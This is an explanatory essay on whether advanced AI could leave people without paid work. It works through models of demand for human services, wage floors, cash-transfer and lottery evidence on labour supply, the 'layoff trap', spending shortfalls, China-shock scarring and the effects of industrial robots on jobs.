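L is now the fraction of a person's time that they spend on human services, and N is the quality of machine-made goods. Spending all of one's time on human services is worth 1, and spending it all on machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). Suppose N is 2. When K is 0.5, time with machine-made goods is worth 0.79, so people prefer human services. When K is 1, it is worth 1.26. Every hour with a human provider then makes the buyer worse off, even if the provider charges nothing, so demand for human services falls to zero.

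Trammell compares this with films he would pay not to watch. He also expects that almost everyone will eventually prefer driverless taxis and would then turn down a taxi with a driver even if it were free.

The result is so extreme partly because the formula gives the last hour with a person the same value as the first. If people value the first few hours a week much more than the rest, they will keep buying those few hours. Some human work, such as childminding or cooking, also saves the buyer's time. Trammell replies that time is not the only limit. A meal cooked by a person replaces a better one, since people can eat only so much, and a handmade chair takes up space. His argument applies to meals, but a parent who hires a childminder does not give up a better evening.

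### Susskind's three limits

Susskind's model of task encroachment ends with no work for people, but he has since named three kinds of work that might remain even if machines do everything better. One is work in which people have a comparative advantage, though he agrees that such work may not pay a living wage.

People prefer a person to do some kinds of work. They may find beauty in human effort, as visitors to the Sistine Chapel do, or enjoy seeing someone reach the limits of human ability. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since 1997, yet the game was more popular in 2022 than at any time since the 1972 title match. People may also want somebody who shares their feelings. Susskind thinks machines can already recognise emotions, sometimes better than people can, but cannot feel them.

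The last kind is work that people believe a human should do for moral reasons, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon. Supporters of human judges may think that only a person can be held responsible, or that a defendant deserves to be judged by a fellow human.

He doubts that any of the three will leave people much work. Few people want a human provider regardless of quality, so patients who now prefer a human doctor may change their minds when the AI saves more lives. People might even come to admire a piece of music because a machine wrote it. Moral objections last only if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants a human judge because people explain their decisions better will stop objecting to an AI judge once it gives better explanations.

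Moral limits may also protect tasks without protecting many jobs. If AI prepares each case and a judge who used to decide five a week can responsibly decide 50, the same caseload needs a tenth as many judges. The public's objections also seem to cover little work. James Riley surveyed 2,357 people about 940 occupations. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), respondents supported automating about 30% of jobs with AI as it is now. They were more willing when AI did the work better and more cheaply, and ruled out only a handful of jobs, including clergy and childcare workers.

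### From spending to jobs

Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about labour's share of income, and a high share doesn't guarantee many jobs. Trammell notes that the share could hold up because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums while everyone else's pay shrinks relative to the economy. Employment depends on how many customers each worker can serve. A singer can sell one recording to millions of people, while a childminder can look after only a few children.

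Suppose each of 100 adults wants ten hours a week of one-to-one service, such as tutoring, massage or therapy. That takes 1,000 hours of work, or 25 full-time jobs. If they receive the service in groups of 20, as in a yoga class, the same ten hours each support about one job. To give 80 of the 100 adults full-time work, each adult would have to receive 32 hours a week of individual attention. The real limit is less strict, because a tailor's work takes little of the customer's time, small children and frail old people need care all day, and people could work shorter weeks. But employing that many people this way would still take a large change in how people live.

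The sectors Imas has in mind, such as care, education and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Private health care and social assistance alone had 23.9 million jobs in June 2026, about 15% of all non-farm payroll jobs, so the 50 million are probably a little under a third of the total. The arts employ far fewer people.

The 50 million jobs include those of dishwashers, billing clerks and laboratory staff whom customers never meet, so the figure is not a count of safe jobs. Most of the other workers have their jobs because no machine has been able to do the work, and nobody knows how many customers would insist on a person if a machine could do it. Many teachers work for the state, and taxes pay for much of health care, so a good part of this employment already depends on public budgets.

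Demand for these services has at least spread over many workers in the past. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2026), in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, find that the things people buy more of as they get richer use more high-skilled and low-skilled work than middle-skilled work. By their estimate, changes in household incomes explain 26% of the growth in high-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016, and 51% of the growth in low-skilled workers' share. Wider gaps between rich and poor account for about a quarter of the whole effect.

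Growing demand has not made care work well paid. The median home health or personal care aide in the United States earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, though few jobs involve closer human contact. Many people can do the work, and if office workers lost their jobs, many more would apply, as they did in the invented town. Several readers of Imas's essay asked who would pay. If the gains from AI go to a small group of owners, those owners can employ cooks, tutors and trainers, but each owner needs only a limited number.

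### A nurse that patients like better

Nursing is the hardest case for Imas because it is one of his main examples, and patients might one day prefer machines for it. A hospital robot could answer the bell in seconds at three in the morning, lift patients without hurting them and never give the wrong dose. Some patients would be less embarrassed if a machine washed them. If patients preferred machines for all of these tasks, hospitals would not want human nurses to do them, even at very low pay.

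Imas accepts that people differ from horses only if replacing the person makes the result worth less to the buyer. He told Patel that his own forecast fails if this is not true of enough jobs. In nursing, it might be true of sitting with a frightened patient or explaining bad news to a family. If such tasks take one hour of an eight-hour shift and machines do the rest, a ward with 16 nurses would need only two. Keeping all 16 would require eight times as much of this human contact as patients and families receive now.

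Cheap robots would free up money to pay human providers. But if a nurse costs $30 an hour and a robot $3, whoever is paying has to value an hour of the nurse's company at least $27 more than an hour of the robot's, and in a hospital the payer is often an insurer or a government. Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, designed an experiment to measure this kind of premium for doctors. Participants choose between a human doctor and an AI at a series of prices, and the experimenters vary details such as whether the participant already knows the doctor. The choices are hypothetical, so they may overstate what people would pay. Imas himself says economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational.

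Patients' wishes could also change as they get used to machines. Imas suggests that evolution might prevent this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, natural selection takes many generations, and patients could get used to robot nurses in ten years.

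## How low pay turns into no job

When the value of work falls, the number of jobs that survive depends on the wage floor, which Susskind's model and Korinek and Suh's simulations leave out. Several factors determine the floor, and a government can change some much more easily than others.

### What sets the floor

People who live only on their wages can't keep a job that doesn't cover food and rent. If the cheapest food, room and bus fares cost $60 a day, an eight-hour job has to pay at least $7.50 an hour. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) adds that employers would gain little by paying less, because people who can't afford to eat properly get less done. This limit doesn't apply to people with other income. A pensioner who owns her house might work at a garden centre for $3 an hour because she enjoys being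 around people.

Benefits that stop when people take a job raise the lowest wage they will accept. Suppose a woman receives $300 a week that she would lose by working. A 40-hour job at $10 an hour pays $400, so she gains $100. If travel and lunches cost $60, she is left with $40, or $1 an hour. A payment she kept either way would not discourage her like this. By covering her rent, it might even let her take a job that pays too little to live on.

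Minimum-wage laws apply even to workers who would accept less. Korinek and Stiglitz note that modest increases in American minimum wages have eliminated hardly any jobs, partly because employers often pay people less than their work is worth. If a cook's work is worth $18 an hour and he earns $12, a $14 minimum wage reduces his employer's profit, but he is still worth employing. If AI then reduces the value of his work to $11 an hour, the same minimum wage puts him out of a job. Past increases are therefore a poor guide to what a minimum wage would do after a large fall in the value of work.

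Employers also pay for more than wages. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $10 an hour, and the firm pays $1 in payroll tax, 50 cents for accident insurance and $2.50 towards a supervisor. The firm loses money unless the worker produces at least $14 of value an hour. Payroll tax falls with pay, but the insurance and supervision costs don't. If he produces less than $3 of value an hour, the firm would lose money even if he worked for nothing.

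Some employers choose to pay more than the going rate because they get better work in return. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage. A night guard who earns $5 an hour more than he could elsewhere is less likely to risk his job by sleeping on shift. When many firms pay efficiency wages, they hire fewer people, and some of the unemployed would do the same jobs for less. Korinek and Stiglitz see efficiency wages as one of two main ways new technology can cause unemployment. The other is the time people need to move into new work.

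Workers' views of fair pay can have the same effect. Suppose machines reduce the value a packer can produce to $12 an hour, but packers think $15 is fair and slow down in proportion when paid less.

- At $15 an hour, a packer adds $12, so the firm loses $3.
- At $10, the packer works at two-thirds speed and adds $8, so the firm loses $2.
- At $5, the packer adds $4, and the firm loses $1.

The firm loses money at every wage, so it hires no packers. AI could make this problem worse by lowering the value of the work while raising the owners' profits, since workers who see profits rise may feel they deserve a raise. But people who badly need a job might work hard for pay they resent.

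### Work worth less than nothing

Some people's work could have a negative value. Suppose an insurance clerk reviews decisions made by AI. His useful corrections are worth $15 an hour, but once every 50 hours he wrongly overrules the AI and costs the company $1,000, an average of $20 an hour. The company would lose $5 an hour even if he worked for free, so it would not hire him, and cutting the minimum wage or payroll tax would not help him.

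Korinek thinks many professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, will increasingly act as a "human veneer" for AI, passing on its advice because they know their own opinions would often make it worse. They might keep their jobs as long as clients trust a person more than a machine, or the law requires a person's signature. Korinek expects these protections to weaken as younger clients get used to AI and governments change the rules.

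### The invented town with different floors

In the invented town of 100 workers, machines do all the work except care. The 30th carer adds $12 of value an hour and the 40th adds $10. Suppose the value each further carer adds falls steadily, to $4 for the 100th. If only the wage floor changes, and everyone wants a job at that wage, the results are as follows.

| Wage floor | People with private jobs | People without | Total wages per hour |
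|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 30 | 70 | $360 |
| $10 | 40 | 60 | $400 |
| $8 | 60 | 40 | $480 |
| $6 | 80 | 20 | $480 |
| $4 or less | 100 | 0 | $400 |

Lowering the minimum wage from $12 to $8 doubles the number of jobs and raises total wages by a third, but lowering it from $6 to $4 cuts total wages by a sixth. Other costs of employing people also reduce the number of jobs. If employers must pay $2 an hour for insurance and supervision on top of a $10 minimum wage, the town has 30 jobs instead of 40.

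### People who can't find work and people who don't want it

Suppose a $10 minimum wage limits the town to 40 jobs. Some of the 60 people without work would accept $8, and some households would pay it, but the law forbids the deal. Economists call these people involuntarily unemployed, because they want work at the going wage and can't get it.

Now suppose there is no such law, but the town shares the machines' gains of $2,540 an hour equally. Each person receives $25.40 an hour without working, slightly more than a delivery driver used to earn. Many might then refuse to wash and lift patients for less than $10 an hour. There could again be 40 people in work and 60 without, but this time the 60 would have turned down jobs.

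The distinction is less clear for someone who turns down $4 an hour because her childcare costs $5 an hour. Taking the job would have left her poorer, so it makes more sense to group her with people who can't find work than with those who live comfortably on dividends.

In a real economy, changes in pay help show why fewer people are working. If employers want fewer workers, they can fill their vacancies for less, or get more applicants at the same pay. If people are leaving work because they have become richer, employers have to offer more. These comparisons should use offers for the same job, because average pay can mislead.

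### What people do when they get money without working

People with more money tend to work less, which economists call the income effect. If AI makes people richer through dividends or government payments, some may turn down jobs that still exist. The size of this effect is hard to measure because people with large investment incomes usually differ from everyone else in other ways too.

Lotteries avoid this problem because they make people richer at random. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chances but won different amounts. Winners of larger prizes immediately earned a little less, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. They estimate that each million kronor won, about $140,000, reduced the share of winners in work by 2 percentage points over the next five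 years, annual earnings by 5.5% of the average, and the working week by 1.3 hours.

The effect was larger in the United States. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare lottery winners with people who won later. They estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. They also find that the share of winners in work fell by 3.7 percentage points for every $100,000 won, more than twice the Swedish effect for the same amount. The fall was 5.2 points among the poorest quarter of winners and 2.3 among the richest.

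If the effect among American lottery winners stayed the same for larger sums, it would take about $1.35 million per person to lower the share of people in work by 50 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, because each extra dollar had a smaller effect on people who won more. But a lottery makes only a few people rich, whereas an AI dividend might go to everyone.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a share of the returns from a fund that invests some of the state's oil income. Each adult and child received $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17%)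 higher in Alaska.

Based on Swedish lottery results, researchers studying Alaska's dividend would have expected it to reduce the share of people in work by 1.7 percentage points. They think the dividend also created jobs, because Alaskans spent some of it at local businesses. They calculate that this should have added back about 1 point, leaving a fall of 0.7 points, which would be hard to detect in a single state. The extra spending would create fewer jobs if machines produced most of what people bought.

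The research group OpenResearch tested larger payments in a three-year experiment partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900. A random third received $1,000 a month, and the rest received $50. The larger payment reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and work by one to two hours a week. Excluding the payments, the $1,000 group's income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's.

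Recipients of cash payments spent longer between jobs, an average of 8.6 months compared with 7.8. Some supporters hope that the payments will let people hold out for better jobs, but the recipients' jobs were no better. They spent most of the extra free time on leisure.

Smaller American trials have had mixed results. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 30 randomised trials for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger trials are more reliable, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer and the average dropout rate, where known, was 37%.

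This evidence doesn't show how people would respond to a permanent payment if wages had also collapsed. Earning $1,000 takes 40 hours at $25 an hour, but 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work, at $5 an hour. A payment that leads few people to stop working today could lead many more to stop if AI had cut their pay.

### Double the pay, with half of adults out of work

Suppose pay has doubled, dividends have risen tenfold, and half of adults do no paid work. This may or may not be the outcome people fear. About 40% of American adults already had no job in January 2017, and earlier retirement could account for much of a rise to 50%. If half of people aged 25 to 54 had no paid work, that would be a much bigger change.

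The same figures could describe two different countries. In one, everyone owns shares, employers offer double the old pay to anyone who wants a job, and half of adults choose free time instead. In the other, half of adults have skills that machines can't match, and their pay has doubled. The rest own no shares, and no employer will hire them at a wage they could live on. The second country has the shortage of jobs that people fear. To tell the two apart, we would need to know who receives the dividends and whether the people without jobs have applied for work.

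Barnett and colleagues would welcome a world in which people no longer needed to work. In *Life after work*, they compare adult work to child labour. Families once sent young children to work because they needed the money, and as machines made families richer, they sent their children to school instead. Barnett and colleagues expect people to come to see adult work in a similar way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

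They also argue that the income would reach most people. In rich countries, public spending on pensions, health care and other support has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% now. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve. They think this risk is small in rich democracies, but most of the world's people live elsewhere.

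Their company, Mechanize, has a business interest in making automation sound attractive, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their comparisons also leave out who controls the money. Working children had parents who could support them once the family was richer. Qatar, their other comparison, pays for its citizens' generous pensions largely from state-owned gas. Private companies own most of today's leading AI systems, so governments would have to tax those companies or take a stake in them to fund similar support.

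People who would still worry about the country of contented shareholders often point to the purpose and status that jobs provide. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that if work gives people meaning, subsidising jobs might be better than paying everyone an income. But they add that most people find a meaningful life after retirement, so other activities may be able to replace work. Being out of work may also be less embarrassing when half of adults have no job, though people might then judge one another by what they own.

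The OpenResearch experiment offers a little evidence on wellbeing. Recipients reported being better off in the first year, but by the second year they were no happier than the comparison group. Most of them had kept working, so we can't infer from this how people would feel if they gave up work completely.

Another worry is that people without jobs could lose bargaining power. Workers can strike, and governments need the tax they pay. People who live on government payments can vote, but they can't withhold anything the economy needs. Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have never been able to stop governments from taxing them to pay for pensions and welfare. That is encouraging, but those governments' economies depended on workers. Korinek thinks a small share of the extra output could compensate everyone whose work lost value, but he expects political obstacles.

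In the country of contented shareholders, people would keep some of this power. If the dividends stopped, many could go back to work at double the old pay, at least until their skills became outdated. People whose work was worth less than the wage floor would have no job to go back to, so they would depend on whoever controlled the payments.

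## Whether fast change could cause lasting joblessness

If the value of many people's work falls below the wage floor, the speed of the fall affects how many of them end up without jobs. If careers last 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year. An occupation can therefore shrink by 2.5% a year without anyone losing a job, as long as young people choose other work. At that rate it takes about 28 years to halve. If employers halve it in three years, only about 7 of every 100 workers retire in that time, and about 43 have to look for other work. Models of automation often omit this problem by letting workers switch tasks instantly.

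### A slow fall or a sudden one

In Restrepo's model of work after AGI, people eventually earn no more than it would cost to rent the compute that could replace them. The path wages take to that level depends on whether automation is limited by the supply of compute or by what AI can do.

Suppose a court interpreter earns $60 an hour, and AI needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of her work. If a unit costs $10, replacing her costs $100, so the court keeps her even though AI can do the job. As companies build data centres and the price falls to $6, she and AI cost the same. After that, her pay falls with the price of compute, to $50 when a unit costs $5 and $20 when it costs $2. This might take 15 years, which would give students time to choose another career.

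Now suppose compute already costs $2 a unit, but no AI can interpret well enough. The interpreter earns $60 until one can, and then $20. Restrepo shows that wages must drop like this when AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, because the extra $40 was paid for a skill that machines lacked. If AI learns a task while those workers still have others that it can't do, they can move to the others, and their wages may jump up or down. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn large premiums, so inequality may rise sharply.

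When compute is the limiting factor, total wages in the model rise throughout. Each group's pay dips while AI takes over one of its tasks, but its workers leave that task gradually. This result depends on assumptions that favour workers, including that more computing in one part of the economy raises the value of labour elsewhere.

Workers in Restrepo's model accept any wage, so none of them becomes jobless. With a wage floor of $25, the interpreter eventually loses her job on either path, but on the sudden path all interpreters lose theirs at about the same time. Courts would take a while to buy and test the software, which would make the change less sudden. Today's AI has features of both paths. Chips are scarce enough that their rental price has risen, but AI's abilities improve in steps, as when Claude Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between two versions.

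### The layoff trap

Layoffs can also lead to more job losses, because workers who lose their pay buy less from other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will replace too many workers even if every firm foresees the damage.

In their model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Suppose there are seven firms, and each pays workers $100 a day per task. With the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration, replacing one worker has these effects:

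1. AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70 a day, before the cost of fitting AI into its work.
2. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits, and so is $70 a day poorer.
3. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so the firms' sales fall by $35.
4. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5 of sales. Its six rivals lose the other $30.

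The firm will replace the worker as long as fitting AI to the task costs less than $65 a day. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop when the fitting cost reached $35. The general formulas for the share of tasks that firms automate are:

firms competing: (s − ℓ/N) / k

firms deciding together: (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales lost across all firms, N is the number of firms, and k is how steeply the fitting cost rises from one task to the next. If the fitting cost rises from $0 for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, competing firms automate 65% of tasks and cooperating firms automate 35%. A firm gains nothing by automating less on its own, because its rivals' layoffs still reduce its sales and it gives up the savings.

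Owners and workers would both be better off if firms automated less. For every task in the example, AI adds $6.13 a day to profit when firms automate 35% of tasks, but only $1.63 when they automate 65%. Workers' average income falls from $100 to $75.50 at 35% automation and to $54.50 at 65%. A tax of $30 on each automated task would make firms pay for the sales their rivals lose and bring automation down to 35%. A basic income paid to everyone would raise all the firms' sales equally, so it would not change how many workers they replace.

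The model does not predict that most people will lose their jobs, but in it, fear of losing customers does not make firms stop automating in time. Even the cooperating firms replace 35% of their workers. The speed of change matters because it affects how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they immediately found jobs that paid as well, sales would not fall and firms would automate the right amount. If they found jobs that paid more, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have so far been too few to show the effect.

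The basic model also assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If layoffs halved the wage to $50 a day, AI would save only $20 per task, and firms would automate 17.5% of tasks instead of 65%. Most people would then keep their jobs, but at half the pay.

The problem remains in the model even if owners spend half their profits on the firms' products. Half of each $70 saved would then seem to replace the $35 that workers no longer spend, but the formula still gives 61% automation. For the last tasks that firms automate, most of the $70 goes on fitting AI into the work, and in the model nobody receives that money. In practice it pays engineers, electricians and chip makers, who buy things too. The model also leaves out jobs that might open in other industries when people spend their money there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that with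 many industries the harm would be greater, since layoffs in each would cut sales in all the others. That is true if total spending falls, but not if it only moves from one industry to another.

### Whether the lost spending comes back

In February 2026, Citrini Research published a popular, stronger version of this argument. Fortune (2026) reports that Citrini predicted "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches shoppers, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". People who lost their pay would buy less, and struggling firms would replace more workers to cut costs, in a loop "with no natural brake".

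The economist Brian Albrecht answers in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that if labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment. He adds that in Citrini's own numbers, technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is also demand.

Albrecht's reply works if somebody invests what the owners save. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, calculates what could happen if nobody does. In his example, output is 100 and workers receive 60% of income. They spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. AI then cuts labour's share to 5%. Prices fall, but people already have enough of most things, so the basic amount they buy whatever their income rises only from 38 to 40. Because one person's spending is another's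 income,

output = basic consumption / (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

This gives output of 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100 before AI and 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52 afterwards. Output nearly halves, although machines could produce far more than before.

With these numbers, output would shrink as soon as labour's share fell below 57%. This calculation greatly overstates the risk of collapse because it leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to keep output at 100, and interest rates might not be able to fall far enough for that. He still thinks a collapse is unlikely. It would require owners to run out of new things to buy and invest in, and governments to do nothing. Patel finds it especially hard to imagine that investors would lose interest in data centres just as AI became able to do everything.

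Central banks can also restore spending by lowering interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and eventually allows 10% more output. If the central bank holds inflation-adjusted interest rates fixed, output falls by about 7%, because income moves from workers, who spend it all, to owners, who save much of it. If the bank instead keeps everyone employed, output grows, and workers eventually consume more than they did before.

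Keeping everyone employed may cause inflation at first. Automation reduces demand for workers, so firms will hire everyone only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that ordinary monetary policy might be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. She said education and training might work better.

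Later, once firms have built most of the machines they want, owners' savings may be so large that only an interest rate below zero would keep everyone employed. Central banks cannot cut rates much below zero, so output and employment could stay too low. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising wages or cutting payroll taxes, which would make hiring cheaper and support workers' spending.

Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes analysts at the investment firm Citadel who think a lasting fall in demand would require conditions including near-total replacement of workers, almost no new investment, no response from governments and unlimited growth in compute. Fornaro and Wolf's slump is a counterexample, because it starts when labour's share of income falls by only three percentage points and the central bank fails to respond. But a 7% fall in output would be a severe recession,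 far short of the end of most paid work.

Governments can also tax or borrow the owners' savings and spend them. Imas told Patel that a quick rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency, and that governments showed during the pandemic how fast they can respond to one. He worries more about a slow shift into worse-paid work, which might never force governments to act. Sudden job losses could therefore bring more help than gradual ones.

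But if machines make most of what people buy, government payments can restore spending without restoring jobs. More spending helps people whose employers have too few customers, but it does little for people whose work is worth less than the wage floor.

### How a temporary loss becomes a lasting one

Suppose a factory closes and a 55-year-old machinist loses her $30-an-hour job. Many of her skills were specific to that factory's machines, so other local employers offer $16. A plant 200 miles away would pay more, but her husband works nearby, and the closure has lowered the value of their house. She turns down the $16 jobs and keeps looking. After two years her knowledge is out of date, and employers wonder why nobody has hired her. At 62 she claims her pension and stops looking. If the factory reopened the next year, she would probably not go back.

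Economists call this kind of lasting damage scarring. The best-measured recent case is the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports that began in the 1990s. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Cheap imports affected American furniture workers much as automation would, because others could now do their work for less.

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared parts of the United States whose factories faced more or less Chinese competition. They estimate that this competition reduced the share of people with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, a little over half of the total fall. By their estimate, it also reduced the overall employment rate by 86% as much, so few of the lost jobs were replaced by other work. In a town of 1,000 adults, that means about 15 fewer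 factory jobs and 13 fewer people in work.

The competition stopped growing around 2010, but employment and incomes in the affected places were still lower in 2019. Bertrand (2021), commenting on these results, notes that workers were expected to move to places with better job prospects but mostly did not. Only immigrants and people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Government payments replaced little of the lost income.

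Places with few graduates, or with only a few industries, did worst. Other shocks had similar effects. Coal-mining areas still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and the places that suffered most in the 2007 to 2009 recession had lower rates ten years after it ended.

These are comparisons between places, so they do not show how many jobs the whole country lost. Cheap imports may have created jobs elsewhere by leaving shoppers with more money to spend.

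Comparisons between places also cannot show what happened to individual workers. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used employment records to follow individuals over time. After 2010, the hardest-hit places gained more jobs than they had lost, but the new jobs were in other industries and went mostly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. Most of the former factory workers stayed in the same places and remained in the labour market, but they did not fully recover their earnings.

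The share of people in work stayed low in these places even though the number of jobs recovered, which can happen when the population grows. If 500 of a town's 1,000 adults have jobs at first and 520 of 1,100 do later, the town has gained 20 jobs, but its employment-to-population ratio has fallen from 50% to 47%. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, the employment gains went mainly to Hispanic and some other groups, while employment fell among US-born Black and white people.

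The China shock therefore harmed many displaced workers mainly by lowering their pay, and the share of people in work stayed lower even after the shock ended. Office workers replaced by AI may cope better, because many are graduates in large cities with many industries, and such places adjusted more easily. But furniture workers who stayed where they were could have moved to a growing city, whereas moving will not help office workers if AI does the same tasks everywhere at once. About 1.5% of adults lost factory jobs to the China shock over almost two decades, so it gives little guidance on what would happen if 15% lost their jobs in five years.

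### Is automation or re-employment at fault?

A few years after the 2008 financial crisis, when many lost jobs had still not come back, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people were wrong to blame automation. He imagined 30 workers making ten hot dogs in buns, with two workers needed for each sausage and one for each bun. If a machine halves the work needed per sausage, the same 30 workers can make 15. Economies had adjusted like this for centuries, even as most farm jobs disappeared.

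Automation had not suddenly increased in 2008, so Yudkowsky concluded that something had gone wrong with re-employment, the process of finding new work. He suspected poor monetary policy or labour-market rules. Germany's unemployment rate had fallen from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after labour reforms, although it had twice as many robots per person as the United States. He also pointed out that many households would hire cooks or cleaners if they could afford them, so people had not run out of uses for human work.

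Later events support him on the 2008 crisis. Imas told Patel that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs is higher in 2026 than at any time except 2000. Automation did not reverse in those years, so it cannot have been what kept people out of work after the crisis.

Yudkowsky also inferred, less convincingly, that something must have changed since the 1960s, when re-employment still worked. Coal areas had the same problem in the 1980s, and re-employment may never have worked well for people who lost jobs suddenly and in one place. During the China shock, all of the United States had the same central bank and federal labour laws, yet the places that faced more import competition lost more jobs and stayed worse off. The size of the shock therefore mattered as well as the system for finding people new work. A slow re-employment process can keep up with gradual automation but fail when automation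 is fast, so joblessness can result from both the slow process and the fast automation.

In his example, hot-dog makers also become bakers immediately, and no machine can make buns. Yudkowsky accepted that much better AI might one day be able to do every job that some people can do, for less money. He thought this unlikely because he expected AI to start improving itself and become far more intelligent than people before it could push them out of the economy. So far, AI has improved in steps, and firms have been able to use each new version. That leaves time for people to lose jobs to AI that is useful but far from superhuman.

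## What earlier automation did to employment

In 1900 about 40% of American workers worked on farms. Fewer than 2% do now, because tractors, harvesters and better seeds let one farmer feed far more people. Yet 80.7% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had paid work in November 2026, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). That is close to the record of 81.9% given in GuruFocus' *Employment Population Ratio* (2025).

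Farm work's share of employment shrank by an average of about 2.5% a year over 120 years. Because the workforce was growing, the number of farm workers shrank more slowly, at a pace that retirements could absorb. The decline was faster in some decades, and many families lost their livelihoods, but much of the adjustment could happen as farmers' children took jobs in factories, shops and offices.

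Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, according to Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Private employers added 6,000 jobs and governments cut 12,000. Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier. Official figures also show the labour force shrinking by a million over the year. Berger attributes this to a change in population estimates and points to an experimental official series in which the labour force grew by 337,000.

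The near-record ratio is weaker evidence about private demand for workers, because it includes public jobs and tax-funded private jobs. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group, calculates in *What's really going on with men and work?* that health care and social assistance accounted for 77% of payroll job growth in 2025. Much of that work depends on public budgets.

### Industrial robots in three countries

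In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies, affected American commuting zones (areas in which people both live and work). They calculated each area's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries with how fast 19 industries adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007, as NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* explains. A town of car factories is therefore more exposed than a town of hospitals, regardless of how many robots its own factories have bought. They used this measure because a factory may buy robots when its orders are growing, so comparing places with many robots and places with few would mislead.

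*Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets* estimates that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut wages by 0.42% and lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. In a town of 1,000 adults where 600 work, that would mean 0.6 of a robot and two fewer people with jobs, so each robot replaces about 3.3 workers. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives the same figure for the United States as a whole.

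Before 1990, the areas most exposed to robots followed the same trends as other areas, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline for some other reason. The effect of robots was also distinct from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment. But the total job loss is small. The MIT Sloan writer Sara Brown puts it at about 400,000 jobs, less than 0.3% of the number of Americans employed in 2017.

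Robots also replaced factory jobs in Germany, but they did not reduce total employment. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used detailed employment records to make a similar comparison between German areas and found that new service jobs fully made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks in the same plant. The losses fell mostly on young people, because factories hired fewer of them.

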